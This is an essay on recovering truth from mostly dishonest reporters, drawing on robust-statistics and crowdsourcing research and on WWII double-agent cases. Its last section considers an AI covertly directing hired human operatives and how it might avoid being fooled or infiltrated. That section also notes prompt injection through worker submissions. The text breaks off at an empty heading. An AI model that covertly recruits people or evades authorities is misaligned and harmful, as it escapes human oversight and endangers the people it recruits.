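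Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. To hide the truth completely, the liars would have to make every pattern equally common. But all the honest reporters give the true pattern, so if they make up more than 1/1,024 of the total, that pattern is more common than average and at least one false pattern must be rarer. The reader can rule out the rarer patterns for every group of ten questions. Only a limited number of very different accounts fit what is left, and a fixed number of random checks is enough to choose one that is right on nearly all the questions. If honest reporters are wrong with probability p, their share must exceed 1/(2 − 2p)^r for groups of r questions, which is about 1 in 357 when r is 10 and p is 10%.

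However, many reporters must have answered each possible group of ten questions. With 100 questions, this takes more than 100^10 reporters, or a hundred billion billion. The result shows how much information can survive when most reports are dishonest, but no human network could have that many reporters.

### Longer lists that are more accurate

Even the best entry on a short list may be only roughly right. Suppose honest reports estimate several quantities, such as the number of guards at each building, and the estimates of each quantity follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of one unit. With earlier methods, the best entry on the list could be wrong by more than a unit no matter how many reports were collected, and the error grew as α fell.

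*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proves that readers can make this error as small as they like by accepting a longer list. To get within ε of the truth, the list needs exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) entries, up to a constant factor in the exponent. No method can do much better. The length doesn't depend on how many quantities the reports cover.

If that constant were 1 and α were 0.3, a list accurate to half a unit would have about 330 entries, and one accurate to a tenth of a unit would have about 10^63. The number of trusted observations needed to choose among the entries grows much more slowly, from roughly 23 to 14,500 on the same assumption. But the faster of Chen and colleagues' two methods may need a number of reports that is exponential in the length of the list. Their result removes a theoretical barrier but has little immediate use for a sponsor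 with 100 operatives.

### A manager who rates a few items

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies similar ideas to crowdsourcing, in which a manager gets many people, often strangers online, to do small tasks. Workers rate items produced by other workers, and the manager wants to find the best items. Some raters may be careless, and others may collude to promote bad items. The manager doesn't know which raters are reliable but can personally rate a few items.

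| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of raters, and also the number of items |
| α | The share of raters who are reliable |
| β | The share of items the manager wants to select, such as the best tenth |
| ε | How far the selected items may fall short of the true best, on average, on a quality scale from 0 to 1 |
| k | The number of items each rater rates |
| k₀ | The number of items the manager rates |

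The manager can, with a probability of at least 99%, select items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible selection. This requires k to be at least a constant times 1/(βα³ε⁴), and k₀ to be at least a constant times log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither formula contains n, so the manager's work does not grow with the number of raters.

This is because reliable raters broadly agree, so they form one large group containing a share α of all raters. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. The manager only has to find out which group to believe, and rating a random sample is enough for that. Similarly, an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

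Finding the groups is harder, because two raters may not have rated any of the same items. The method therefore fits a simple pattern to all the ratings together.

The manager can't skip the personal ratings if fewer than half of the raters are reliable, because dishonest raters could copy the way reliable people rate but shuffle the items, giving the best item's ratings to a poor one.

The theorem doesn't specify the constants. If both were 1, the formulas would give these numbers:

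| Reliable raters | Items selected | Allowed shortfall | Ratings by each rater | Ratings by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | best half | 0.2 | 5,800 | 140 |
| 30% | best half | 0.2 | 46,000 | 180 |
| 30% | best tenth | 0.1 | 3.7 million | 5,800 |

Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies each rater's work by eight but barely affects the manager's. The case in the second row would also require at least 46,000 items, since no rater rates the same item twice. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a sponsor whose 100 operatives send 50 reports each.

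These amounts of work suffice in the worst case, and the method may succeed with much less. Steinhardt and colleagues say that k is probably higher than necessary. They suggest a formula that might be achievable and would reduce the 46,000 in the second row to about 100. The manager's share is already close to the minimum.

### Checking the questions that divide the reporters

A reader can also save its checks for questions on which reporters disagree. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) use this idea to learn a general rule from examples labelled by a mostly dishonest crowd.

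A simplified version works even for small groups. Suppose that 20 of 100 reporters are honest and never make mistakes, and that everyone answers the same yes-or-no questions. If more than 80 give the same answer, at least one of them is honest, so the answer is true and needs no check. Otherwise, at least 20 people gave each answer. The reader checks the truth and drops everyone who was wrong, which removes at least 20 liars, then applies the same reasoning to those who remain. All 80 liars are gone after at most four checks, and the reader gets the right answer to every question along the way.

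Zeng and Shen extend this to honest workers who sometimes make mistakes, and the number of checks needed still doesn't grow with the amount of data. But their proof requires honest workers to be very accurate. If 20% of workers are honest, each of those workers must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on any question.

This approach works even against doubled operatives who tell the truth until one lie matters. When they lie about tonight's guards, the loyal operatives contradict them, and the sponsor knows which question to check. However, at least one loyal operative must have seen the building, and the sponsor must be able to check that building before it acts, in which case it might not have needed to ask anyone.

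### Experiments with dishonest crowds

Researchers usually test these methods by adding simulated adversaries to a real or simulated crowd. In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers, five known experts and up to 40 adversaries who usually gave wrong answers. One method gave more weight to workers who had agreed with the crowd. It did worse than a simple majority vote once adversaries made up about 30% of the crowd, probably because adversaries who sway the crowd's answers also gain weight by agreeing with those answers.

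Two methods that estimated the probability of each answer stayed accurate until about 35% of the crowd was adversarial, though their results became more erratic. Both also allowed paying for an expert's answer when their estimates were uncertain, so trusted checks may explain part of their advantage.

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, achieved more without outside information. Their method estimates each worker's skill from how often pairs of workers agree, and discards extreme values as it goes, much like the filter Anand and Pappas used on language models. They added adversaries to 17 real sets of answers and compared their method with twelve others. It performed best on 16 of the sets, and on several large ones it was the only method that still worked when about half of the workers were corrupt.

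Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker and covers only up to about 16% adversaries in a crowd of ten billion. In their simulations, the most damaging adversaries coordinated closely and answered correctly some of the time, but less than half.

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) tested what happens when more than half of the workers are adversaries. Their method divides workers into two groups according to how often each pair agrees. One version treats the larger group as honest, while another uses the group that contains a single worker already known to be honest.

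They tested both versions on six real crowds of between 39 and 269 workers. The two performed similarly until about half of the workers were adversaries. Beyond that point, the assumption of an honest majority was false, and the version that relied on one trusted worker instead did better than every other method they tested.

The adversaries in these tests corrupted either 50% or 90% of the items. Traganitis and Giannakis also simulated a crowd in which adversaries corrupted fewer items and imitated honest workers on the rest. When the corrupted share was small, the method put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries.

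### Random audits and the rare lie

Suppose a doubled operative lies in 1% of reports, and the sponsor checks 50 reports chosen at random. Each check has a 99% chance of finding a true report, so the operative has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of passing all 50.

| Share of reports that are lies | Chance of escaping 50 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | less than one in a trillion | 5 |
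| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 60% | 299 |

Passing the audits should reassure the sponsor only slightly. If the sponsor initially saw a 20% chance that the operative was lying at this rate, passing 50 audits would reduce that to about 13%.

The table also assumes that the sponsor can recognise a lie, but loyal operatives make mistakes, so a false report doesn't prove disloyalty. If a loyal operative is wrong 10% of the time and a doubled one is wrong 11% of the time, the sponsor would need about 10,000 audits to tell them apart with 95% reliability.

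A single decisive lie is even harder to catch. If only one of an operative's 1,000 reports is false, 50 random audits have a 5% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require 950 audits. Meister and Valiant give a similar example, in which the reports show that nearly all of n statements are true but contain no information about which few might be false. Any method then needs a number of checks proportional to n to find the exceptions reliably.

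This is why their main guarantee, like the one for the manager, allows a small share of errors. That is fine for choosing translations, since one bad translation in a thousand does little harm. But an opponent can choose where the error falls. An account of 1,000 buildings can meet a 99.9% standard of accuracy and still be wrong about the one the sponsor is going to enter.

Audits of past reports can't expose an operative who has told only the truth so far, so the sponsor has to check the decisive report before acting on it. A later check might identify the liar, but it would come too late to prevent the harm.

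### When the opponent can stage what the sponsor sees

Trusted checks help only if they are accurate, outside the opponent's control and unpredictable to the reporters. Most methods that use them also require honest reporters to resemble one another. An opponent who controls the building can undermine all of these conditions.

An adversary can make a check misleading by staging the scene. If it knows when a satellite will pass overhead, it can send the guards indoors for ten minutes. The photograph is genuine, but the sponsor draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the example with 20 honest reporters and 80 liars, one such check would lead the reader to drop all 20 honest reporters. The liars could then agree on everything, so no disagreement would prompt another check. If the staging also fools the loyal operatives, nobody will report the truth, so the reader can't use a check to find it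 among the accounts.

The opponent can also leave every observation true but control which ones the sponsor gets. Charikar and colleagues assume that the trusted data come from the same source as the honest data, and Meister and Valiant assume that the reader's checks fall on questions chosen at random. If the opponent hides the bank, the depot and the station, and the three accounts differ only on those buildings, the sponsor can check the other 37 and still not know which account to believe.

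Keeping checks unpredictable is difficult even without staging. Crowdsourcing platforms often mix in "gold" questions whose answers they already know. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that if the pool of gold questions is small, workers see them repeatedly and flag them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini showed that colluding workers can exploit the pool's limited size. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) notes that an attacker with many false worker accounts may also identify the gold questions and adapt to avoid detection. A reporter who recognises every audit is certain to pass all 50.

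Steinhardt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having the manager rate items only after everyone else has finished. But an opponent that can move the guards doesn't need to predict the audits. It can leave the building unguarded every Friday for two months, so its operatives' reports of unguarded Fridays are true and will pass any check, and then post guards on the Friday that matters.

The last condition, that honest reporters resemble one another, is mild for people who rate translations. Steinhardt and colleagues require that reliable raters tend to agree when the manager thinks one item is much better than another. They doubt that raters who fail this test should count as reliable. But loyal operatives can fail a similar test because they may see different things.

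An opponent can cause this deliberately. Suppose again that 30 of 100 operatives are loyal, and the opponent shows them three different scenes, so they form three groups of ten with conflicting accounts. The 70 doubled operatives form two groups of 35, each with its own false account. A reader who looks for groups of at least 30 will find only the two false accounts. A true check might contradict both, which would at least show that something was wrong. The reader could then consider groups as small as ten, but the list might grow to as many as ten accounts, and at most one of the three from loyal operatives would be true.

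## Three wartime spy networks compared with the models

During the Second World War, Britain and Germany each took over spy networks that the other relied on. The deceived side in each case had other sources of evidence and plenty of time to use them, so these cases show how the models' formal limits compare with what people did.

### Britain's control of German spies

MI5, Britain's internal security service, caught spies working for the Abwehr, German military intelligence, and had many of them keep reporting to Germany under British direction. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claims that MI5 ran the entire German spy network in Britain for most of the war. Masterman, an Oxford historian who had worked on the operation, wrote the book in 1945 as a secret report.

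If Masterman's claim is right, the number of corrupt reporters, f, was close to or equal to the total, n. But he limits the claim to the period between the fall of France in 1940 and the Allied return there in 1944, when legal travellers from the Continent could enter Britain only through Sweden or Portugal. Before France fell, spies could arrive with ordinary visitors. One German who later worked for MI5 came to Britain in early 1940 to negotiate the sale of a patent bandage.

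For years MI5 did not know that it controlled every German agent in Britain. The Germans had told one recruit to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until a contact approached, which suggested that they had another agent in the city. MI5 therefore had its double agents avoid any lie that an unknown spy might contradict. Masterman later thought this caution had wasted opportunities.

Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, a post on a research blog, calls British control "an article of faith". It notes that MI5 reported controlling all the active networks in July 1942, and that the official historian Michael Howard later endorsed the claim. Howard wrote that the Radio Security Service, which hunted for illegal transmitters, had found no uncontrolled agents. This is good evidence that no other spy was using a radio, but weaker evidence about spies who sent letters. After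 the war, the Allies examined German intelligence records. Norman Holmes Pearson, who worked in counter-espionage during the war, writes in the foreword to Masterman's book that these records gave the British no reason to doubt their success.

When f is close to n, cross-checking can do more harm than good. If the Abwehr had 20 operatives in Britain and MI5 controlled 19 of them, the Abwehr could compare their reports in 190 pairs. MI5 would control both operatives in 171 of these pairs and could make them agree. The other 19 pairs would all include the one loyal operative, who would contradict everyone else whenever MI5 lied. An officer who dropped the source with the most contradictions would therefore drop the loyal operative.

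The Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX (a double cross), met weekly from January 1941 to decide what the double agents could say. It prevented glaring contradictions between the agents but also kept their reports from being too similar, so a filter for copied reports would probably have found nothing wrong.

Masterman lists five sources Germany had besides the Abwehr's operatives: aerial reconnaissance, intercepted radio messages, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, and what the Germans had learned before 1940 and could check against newspapers. MI5 did not claim to control any of these, so it had to avoid lies that they would expose, or the British had to stage false evidence for them to find, such as dummy landing craft.

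### How the British knew that the Germans believed them

The British could also read many of the Abwehr's own messages. According to HistoryNet, an early double agent codenamed Snow gave them the frequencies, times and message headings that the Abwehr used to contact its spies. This helped codebreakers find the Abwehr's other radio traffic, which they were beginning to read by April 1940. Throughout 1941, the British regularly learned from decrypted messages that new spies were on their way.

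Many new spies also had the name of someone in Britain to contact in an emergency. Masterman says this person was almost always already working for MI5, so a link meant to protect loyal newcomers exposed them instead.

The decrypts showed that the Abwehr was passing the double agents' reports on to Berlin and that the Germans believed them. In most of the models, a liar knows the reader's procedure but does not see what the reader concludes. MI5 could see what the Germans concluded, so it could learn which stories worked and adjust the next ones. The Germans' questions also revealed their plans. When they stopped asking about beach defences, for example, it suggested that they had given up on invading.

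MI5 could also judge, more crudely, how much the Germans trusted their supposed spies by how much money they sent them. The payments came to about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945 and covered much of the cost of the deception operation.

### Garbo's 27 invented sub-agents

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism, approached the British three times in 1941, and they turned him away each time. He then persuaded the Abwehr in Madrid to send him to England as a spy, but went to Lisbon instead, where he used a guidebook, reference works and a few magazines to write reports that appeared to come from England. MI5's *Agent GARBO* says that he told the Germans there were men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine, and his controller apparently knew no more about Glasgow than he did.

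At this point Pujol was inventing reports under no one's direction, as a fabricator does, though his motive was political. The British brought him to London in April 1942 and gave him the codename Garbo. By 1944, he and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented 27 sub-agents. This was a Sybil attack in which one party controlled 28 identities, counting Pujol's own.

Each sub-agent had a full life story. One was an indiscreet American sergeant, and another was a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea. *The Garbo network*, a page on a website about Pujol, also lists a KLM pilot and an official at the Ministry of Information. Some sub-agents had separate channels to the Germans. Agent 3, a wealthy Venezuelan in Glasgow, wrote to them in English as Pedro, with his own secret ink and a Lisbon address they had given him. His brother, Agent 5, supposedly moved to Toronto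 and wrote from there.

To do this, Pujol and Harris wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, or about 630,000 words in all. More than 500 radio messages passed between Garbo and Madrid from January 1944 to D-Day, the Allied landing in Normandy on 6 June. Douceur's tests of resources would not have stopped an intelligence service that could devote this much time to the work.

The Germans had told Pujol to recruit a network, so they accepted its members on his word alone. This matches Douceur's vouching rule when one voucher is enough. An Abwehr officer might have noticed that all 27 sub-agents had come through one man, but a real spy who recruited 27 people and kept them apart for safety would have produced the same pattern.

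The Germans could have asked to meet a few sub-agents in Lisbon or Madrid. MI5 would then have had to find someone to play each part or explain why none of them could travel. Masterman advised that a double agent with an imaginary helper should meet a real person in that role, because otherwise he would probably break down if the Germans questioned him in a neutral country. The Germans could also have sent someone to look for the Venezuelan in Glasgow, but that person might well have been working for MI5 too.

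The Germans did set one good test, apparently by accident, when they asked for a report on the Isle of Wight, which MI5 thought a spy would have found difficult or impossible to enter. MI5 made up a story, like something from a spy novel, in which Agent 5 slipped in secretly. A sceptical reader could have taken this as a reason to doubt that Agent 5 existed, but the Germans believed it and thought more highly of him.

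Three days after D-Day, Garbo told his most important lie: that the Normandy landings were a diversion and a large army was still waiting in south-east England to attack the Pas de Calais, further along the French coast. The army did not exist. The Germans kept two armoured divisions and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. Garbo was only partly responsible for this, because other double agents supported the story and Hitler had expected an attack there from the start.

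The landings gave the Germans an undeniable fact to check their sources against. But Garbo's story accounted for the landings, so only the absence of a second attack could count against it, and that evidence took weeks to build up. On 29 July the Germans told Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross.

No German check is known to have exposed the invented sub-agents. Pujol made his own part public in an autobiography in 1985.

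### The Englandspiel

In the Netherlands, the Germans deceived the British. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported resistance in occupied Europe, trained Dutch operatives and sent them in, many by parachute. SOE therefore knew how many there were and that they were real, but it did not know that the Germans had captured them and were using their radios. The Germans called this operation the Englandspiel, or England game.

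Each radio operator had a code to keep messages secret and a security check, a deliberate mistake known only to the operator and London, to show that the operator was free. Operators captured by the Germans could give up the code but leave the check out of their messages. A correct code would then show only that someone had the key, as with the generals' signatures, while the missing mistake would warn London that the operator was a prisoner.

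Huub Lauwers's security check was to make a deliberate error in the 16th letter of a message, or in a multiple such as the 32nd. The Germans arrested him on 6 March 1942. They already knew a lot about British codes from earlier prisoners and captured messages, so he gave them his code. But he falsely told them that his check was to write "step" or "stip" instead of "stop".

Lauwers had sent 17 messages with the correct check before his arrest, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. On 19 March he left the check out of his first message under German direction. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was receiving SOE's messages at the time and reported that it was missing. The head of SOE's Dutch section blamed the omission on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or interference.

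One missing check might well have an innocent explanation. Under Laplace's rule for estimating chances from a short record, an operator who has been right 17 times out of 17 has about a 1 in 19 chance of being wrong the next time. The chance of three mistakes in a row is about 1 in 1,330. If captured operators always leave out the check, a sponsor who at first put the chance of capture at 10% should be more than 99% sure of it after three messages without the check. But SOE investigated each missing check separately and did not look at the pattern over time.

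SOE also thought the checks were too simple to prove much. It judged messages mainly by their content, which Hermann Giskes, the Abwehr officer in charge, was writing. Clerks sometimes decoded only the parts of a message that seemed relevant, leaving out the letters that contained the check.

A more careful reader could have concluded from the evidence that Lauwers was under German control. Shortly before his arrest, the Germans had made an MI6 operator, Willem van der Reyden, send a message. Van der Reyden left out his security check, and MI6 broke off contact.

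SOE even helped the Germans correct their mistake. When another prisoner, Han Jordaan, failed to include his check, London reminded him to use it and asked him to teach it to someone else. Jordaan then had little choice but to give it to Giskes.

### Warnings that did not depend on the security check

By his own account, Lauwers also hid the word "caught" in his messages, first in pieces and later in full, but SOE staff in London did not notice. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later said he had become suspicious because the Dutch messages, unlike those from agents in other countries, contained no coding errors. Frightened agents working in secret were more likely to make such errors than German cryptographers at a desk. Marks sent one operator a message so garbled that he thought only a professional codebreaker could read it, and got a reply. He reported his suspicions in January 1943, but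 SOE took months to act.

The Royal Air Force had evidence independent of the operatives. Its planes met no opposition on their way to the drop zones, but in less than a year the Germans shot down 12 of them on the way home. This evidence was close to a trusted check. It suggested that the Germans knew when and where the drops would take place, though it did not identify any particular traitor.

SOE meanwhile put its remaining free operatives in touch with the captured ones. In April 1942 it told Lauwers's group, already under German control, to contact an operative at an address in Haarlem. The Germans found him there and used his information to find others. They arrested six operatives in less than two weeks. From late May they met nearly every new arrival at the landing site, and each one they met increased both n and f by one.

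Counts of the captured agents range from about 40 to 54, and by the higher count only four survived. Aircrew Remembered's *Loss of Joseph Bukkens and Gerrit van Os* (1944) describes a plaque at the Mauthausen concentration camp that names the Dutch agents whom the Germans killed there on 6 and 7 September 1944.

Two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped in the autumn of 1943 and reached Switzerland, where they told Dutch diplomats what had happened. Giskes used a captured radio to warn London that the two men were now working for Germany, and when they reached Britain, the British locked them up until after D-Day. The theory of mutual checking also allows corrupt reporters to successfully accuse honest ones.

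The escape still ruined the deception. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a review of original German papers, quotes Giskes's message of 24 November 1943. He was running 11 radio links with the British but considered the operation practically hopeless. In April 1944 he ended it with a mocking message that complained about the lack of recent business.

### What the models leave out

The three deceived sponsors knew very different things about their networks.

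| | British Double-Cross system | Garbo | Englandspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the sponsor count its reporters? | Only as names, some of them invented | No, 28 names stood for one party | Yes |
| Who controlled them? | MI5 | MI5 | The Abwehr and German security police |
| Evidence from outside the network | Aerial photographs, prisoners, newspapers, embassies | The same, and later the landings | Aircraft losses, escaped prisoners |
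| What revealed the truth? | British disclosure after the war | British disclosure and Pujol's autobiography | Escaped prisoners |

The models assume that the reader wants to know who is lying, but many Abwehr officers had good reasons not to find out. Any officer could recruit and run a spy, and his prestige, and probably his income, depended on that spy's reputation. Masterman found that when Berlin doubted a double agent, the agent's German controller was the strongest defender. The controller might also pass on a report without naming the agent, so his superiors could not compare that agent's reports even if they wanted to.

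MI5 once ran a double agent badly on purpose. It hoped the Germans would spot him and conclude that their other agents, who behaved differently, were genuine, but the Germans went on trusting him.

SOE also had reasons to avoid bad news. It was a new service and a rival of MI6. In notes to an article on the Englandspiel, Van Der Mandele says that until March 1943 SOE had only two other major assets to show for its work, apart from Churchill's enthusiasm. He suggests that a psychologist might diagnose tunnel vision.

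Most of the models treat a false report as evidence against whoever sent it, but the Germans often did not. MI5's double agents repeatedly reported preparations for an invasion of Norway that never came, and MI5 expected this to expose them. The Germans instead thought the agents had made an honest mistake, or that the Allies had changed their plans. Suppose a loyal spy had a 50% chance of mistaking dummy landing craft for real ones, while a double agent would be certain to report them as real. The false report would then only double the odds that the spy was a double agent.

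In most of the models, lying also has no downside except the risk of discovery. MI5 had to give the Germans true information, often for months or years, before an agent could tell an important lie. The Twenty Committee had to weigh the harm each true report would do against the benefit the agent was likely to bring. A deceived sponsor may therefore gain from a double agent for a long time, even if the final lie does it more harm than the earlier reports did good.

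MI5 could limit the harm of giving the Germans true information by controlling when it arrived. In November 1942 one of Garbo's invented agents reported that a convoy had left Scotland in Mediterranean camouflage, a true warning of the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late. The Germans called the report magnificent, according to MI5. An audit that checked only whether reports were true would have rated this one highly, even though the Germans could not use it.

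The number of honest reporters also depended on what the liars did. According to Britain's official history, Garbo sent so much material that the Germans in Spain stopped trying to get new spies into Britain. In the models, extra reports at worst waste the reader's time or add votes to the wrong side, but Garbo's reports also kept the Germans from looking for sources who might have been honest.

The worst-case models assume that all the corrupt reporters cooperate fully with the opponent, but Lauwers was trying to warn London. If the sponsor pays attention, a prisoner who can send even a small signal without the opponent's knowledge is much less dangerous than a willing traitor.

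### Why famous cases cannot show how often this happens

These cases show that an opponent can control nearly all of a sponsor's operatives for years, but not how often this happens. They are well known because the deceptions succeeded and people later revealed them. Masterman wanted to publish partly because this was a success story and the public thought poorly of the secret services. A government is less likely to release an account of a double agent who failed to deceive anyone.

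Accounts of the famous cases also mention some deceptions that failed. Before the Englandspiel succeeded with Lauwers, the Germans had tried to deceive London with two captured MI6 radios, and MI6 saw through both attempts. Masterman says that MI5 almost always failed when it tried to tempt the Germans into recruiting someone MI5 had chosen. He also attributes MI5's success to extraordinary luck and warns that it is unlikely to happen again. However, Van Der Mandele cites the historian M. R. D. Foot as evidence that other SOE sections, like the Dutch section, missed signs that the Germans were operating captured radios.

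Deceptions that nobody discovered would not appear in the record, so the known cases could make successful deception seem more or less common than it was. They are also weak evidence of which checks usually work, because a deception that a check exposed in the first week would not have become famous enough to study.

The surviving accounts are not fully reliable either. A Dutch enquiry after the war left the Englandspiel "wrapped in mystery", according to The Spectator's *Counter-Espionage* (1953). The CIA review found that Giskes and Joseph Schreieder, the security police officer who worked with him, disagreed in their memoirs on many small points. For example, Giskes remembered a thin crescent moon behind clouds on the night they captured the first parachutist, while Schreieder remembered moonlight bright enough to drive without headlights.

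## What the limits imply for an AI directing human operatives

British and German officers could meet some of the people whose reports they read, but an AI sponsor would have only messages and instrument readings. Nobody has documented an AI that covertly runs operatives, so the nearest evidence comes from open markets where software can already hire people.

### What task markets ask workers to prove

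RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, and an AI agent can choose the worker. The requester sets a task and specifies the proof it wants, and the site holds the payment until the requester has reviewed that proof.

Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 listings publicly available there on 20 February 2026. Requesters had posted 99 of them through interfaces built for software. People can use these interfaces too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote the 99, and the count misses any software that posted through the ordinary website. The site labelled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99, so its labels don't help distinguish AI requesters from human ones.

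Seven listings came from an automated system called GroundAssist. Workers were to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to an address where software would collect it. Mehta and Deshkumar infer that no human reviewed the results. This is close to a machine reading reports from humans, and workers could easily fabricate those reports. Someone who copied the hours from the library's website and invented the time of the call would probably have sent the right answer.

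*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited a larger set of listings from 31 May 2026. All but one of the 981 listings came from RentAHuman, and 779 offered a real task. Two people read each listing and recorded what the worker had to do or provide, and a third settled disagreements.

| What the requester wanted | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
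| A photograph | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| A video | 26.6% |
| Work or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

The site labelled the requester as human in 676 of these listings and as an agent or bot in 72. The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names. They included requests for photographs more often than the others (56.9% against 35.1%) and requests for proof of location less often (2.8% against 11.7%), but YeckehZaare does not consider either difference confirmed.

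The listings show what requesters asked for, not what workers sent or whether it was genuine. Even a listing's status is little evidence of what was done, since 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" in the February data had no positions filled. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a small job and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

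### Whether the models' assumptions would hold

An AI sponsor could satisfy some of the models' assumptions better than others.

| What the models assume | What an AI sponsor would have | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The reader knows how many people report | A count of accounts, and perhaps of people | Every limit stated as a share of n |
| At most f of them are corrupt | A guess | Majority votes and mutual checking |
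| Their recruitment is independent | Often one channel for everyone | The value of agreement |
| Honest reporters can observe the fact | Often true of buildings, rarely of loyalties | Majority votes and mutual checking |
| The reader is uncorrupted | Software that others may influence | All the results for a single reader |
| Some checks bypass the reporters | Possibly, if the opponent can't stage them | Recovery from a corrupt majority |

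The number of reporters is probably the easiest of these to establish. RentAHuman shows requesters whether it has verified a profile. Good identity checks could show that seven accounts belong to seven people, but not whether all seven answer to the same party.

A limit on the number of corrupt reporters has to come from outside the reports. An established intelligence service may have a record of how many of its past agents turned out to be double agents, although it will have missed some. A new AI sponsor would have no such record, and the true number would depend on how hard its opponents were trying.

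Honest workers may also be unable to answer the question. Krook mentions a RentAHuman task to survey the quality of a high school in Haiti. A stranger could count the classrooms but might badly misjudge the teaching. Workers on such sites usually see only their immediate instructions, so they may not know which details matter. For example, someone asked to photograph a door might not mention the guard beside it.

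The assumption that the reader of the reports is uncorrupted is more doubtful for an AI than for a person. A language model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a worker's profile or submitted result could contain such instructions, though they found no example and call the threat theoretical. If the attack worked, one corrupt reporter could change how the AI treated all the others, and the limits based on counting reporters would no longer apply. Whoever controls the computers the AI runs on might also be able to read its records or change its instructions.

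The AI might also run as several copies. If each copy heard from the operatives separately and the copies had to act together, they would face the generals' problem, and the one-third limit would apply to them.

### When the proof and the news have one author

A photograph from a worker is not a trusted check, because the person under suspicion supplies it. An opponent can sometimes arrange news from elsewhere too, though it may look more independent.

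Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, says it did this to Russia in late 2025. Russia had offered $500,000 for Denis Kapustin, who commanded the Russian Volunteer Corps, a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine. On 27 December the Corps announced that a drone had killed him. RFE/RL reported that some Ukrainians mourned him while Russian bloggers celebrated. Five days later HUR revealed that he was alive.

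HUR had also made a video in which one drone hit Kapustin's minibus and another filmed it burning. According to ArmyInform's *Half a million dollars for a video* (2026), the Russian services that had ordered the killing believed the video and paid Ukrainian intelligence officers the half million dollars. This is HUR's account, and RFE/RL reports the payment only as a claim. If the account is true, the sponsor had a video from its supposed operatives and a public announcement that seemed to confirm it, but its opponent had arranged both.

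In the earlier example, a sponsor sees a 5% chance that one opponent controls all its reporters. If those reporters imitate honest ones well, agreement among the reports can never make a sponsor who started at even odds more than 95% confident. Suppose the sponsor also has a camera that is right 90% of the time. If the opponent can't influence the camera, a picture that matches the reports raises the maximum to about 99.4%. If the opponent can make the camera show anything it likes, a matching picture lowers the maximum to about 94.5%. This is because a camera free of the opponent's influence is sometimes wrong, while a staged picture always matches the reports, so a match is slight evidence of staging.

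### Why an AI sponsor might be badly placed

An AI that recruits strangers online has to use channels that anyone can join, including police officers and journalists. LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026), shortened from an investigation by the news outlet Vot Tak, describes a human-run network that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attributes to Russia. Vot Tak counted more than 20 million of the network's job advertisements on Telegram since the start of 2026. One of its reporters answered an advertisement, posing as a Ukrainian living in Lithuania, and the recruiter spent several days offering him assignments. Journalists also posed as recruits when reporting for OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024).

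The authorities could therefore supply a large share of the applicants. Suppose a sponsor hires seven people at random from a large pool.

| Share of applicants whom the authorities control | Chance that they control at least four of the seven |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% |

The officers' share of the pool depends on how many other people apply. If a job is so dangerous or repugnant that only ten other people would take it, ten officers can make up half the pool. Once half the reporters are corrupt, Kosut and Tong's result applies, and no way of comparing the reports can guarantee the right answer.

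Websites that offer contract killings are an extreme case of relying on remote operatives. NZ Herald reported that experts and police regard almost all of these sites as scams and that nobody has linked a known murder to any of them. Several customers are in prison because police caught them after they paid. As far as anyone knows, every operative these customers relied on was a fabricator.

Authorities who control the communication channel may not need to corrupt any operatives. The US Department of Justice announced in 2021 that the FBI had been running ANOM, a company that made encrypted phones. Criminals sold more than 12,000 of the devices and services to over 300 criminal groups, and the FBI collected more than 27 million messages. Even if the users were all loyal to each other, the FBI could read their messages, so counting traitors would not have revealed the problem. An opponent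 reading the messages also learns what the sponsor believes, as MI5 did from decrypted German messages.

An AI sponsor can't meet its operatives, which makes false identities harder to detect. A meeting shows that a particular person exists and makes it harder for one person to pose as seven, though it doesn't prove loyalty. An AI would have to send someone else and depend on that person's report. It could ask operatives to check one another, but secrecy would require keeping them apart. Having copies of itself review the reports would add little, because the copies would share its mistakes.

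### What might help an AI sponsor

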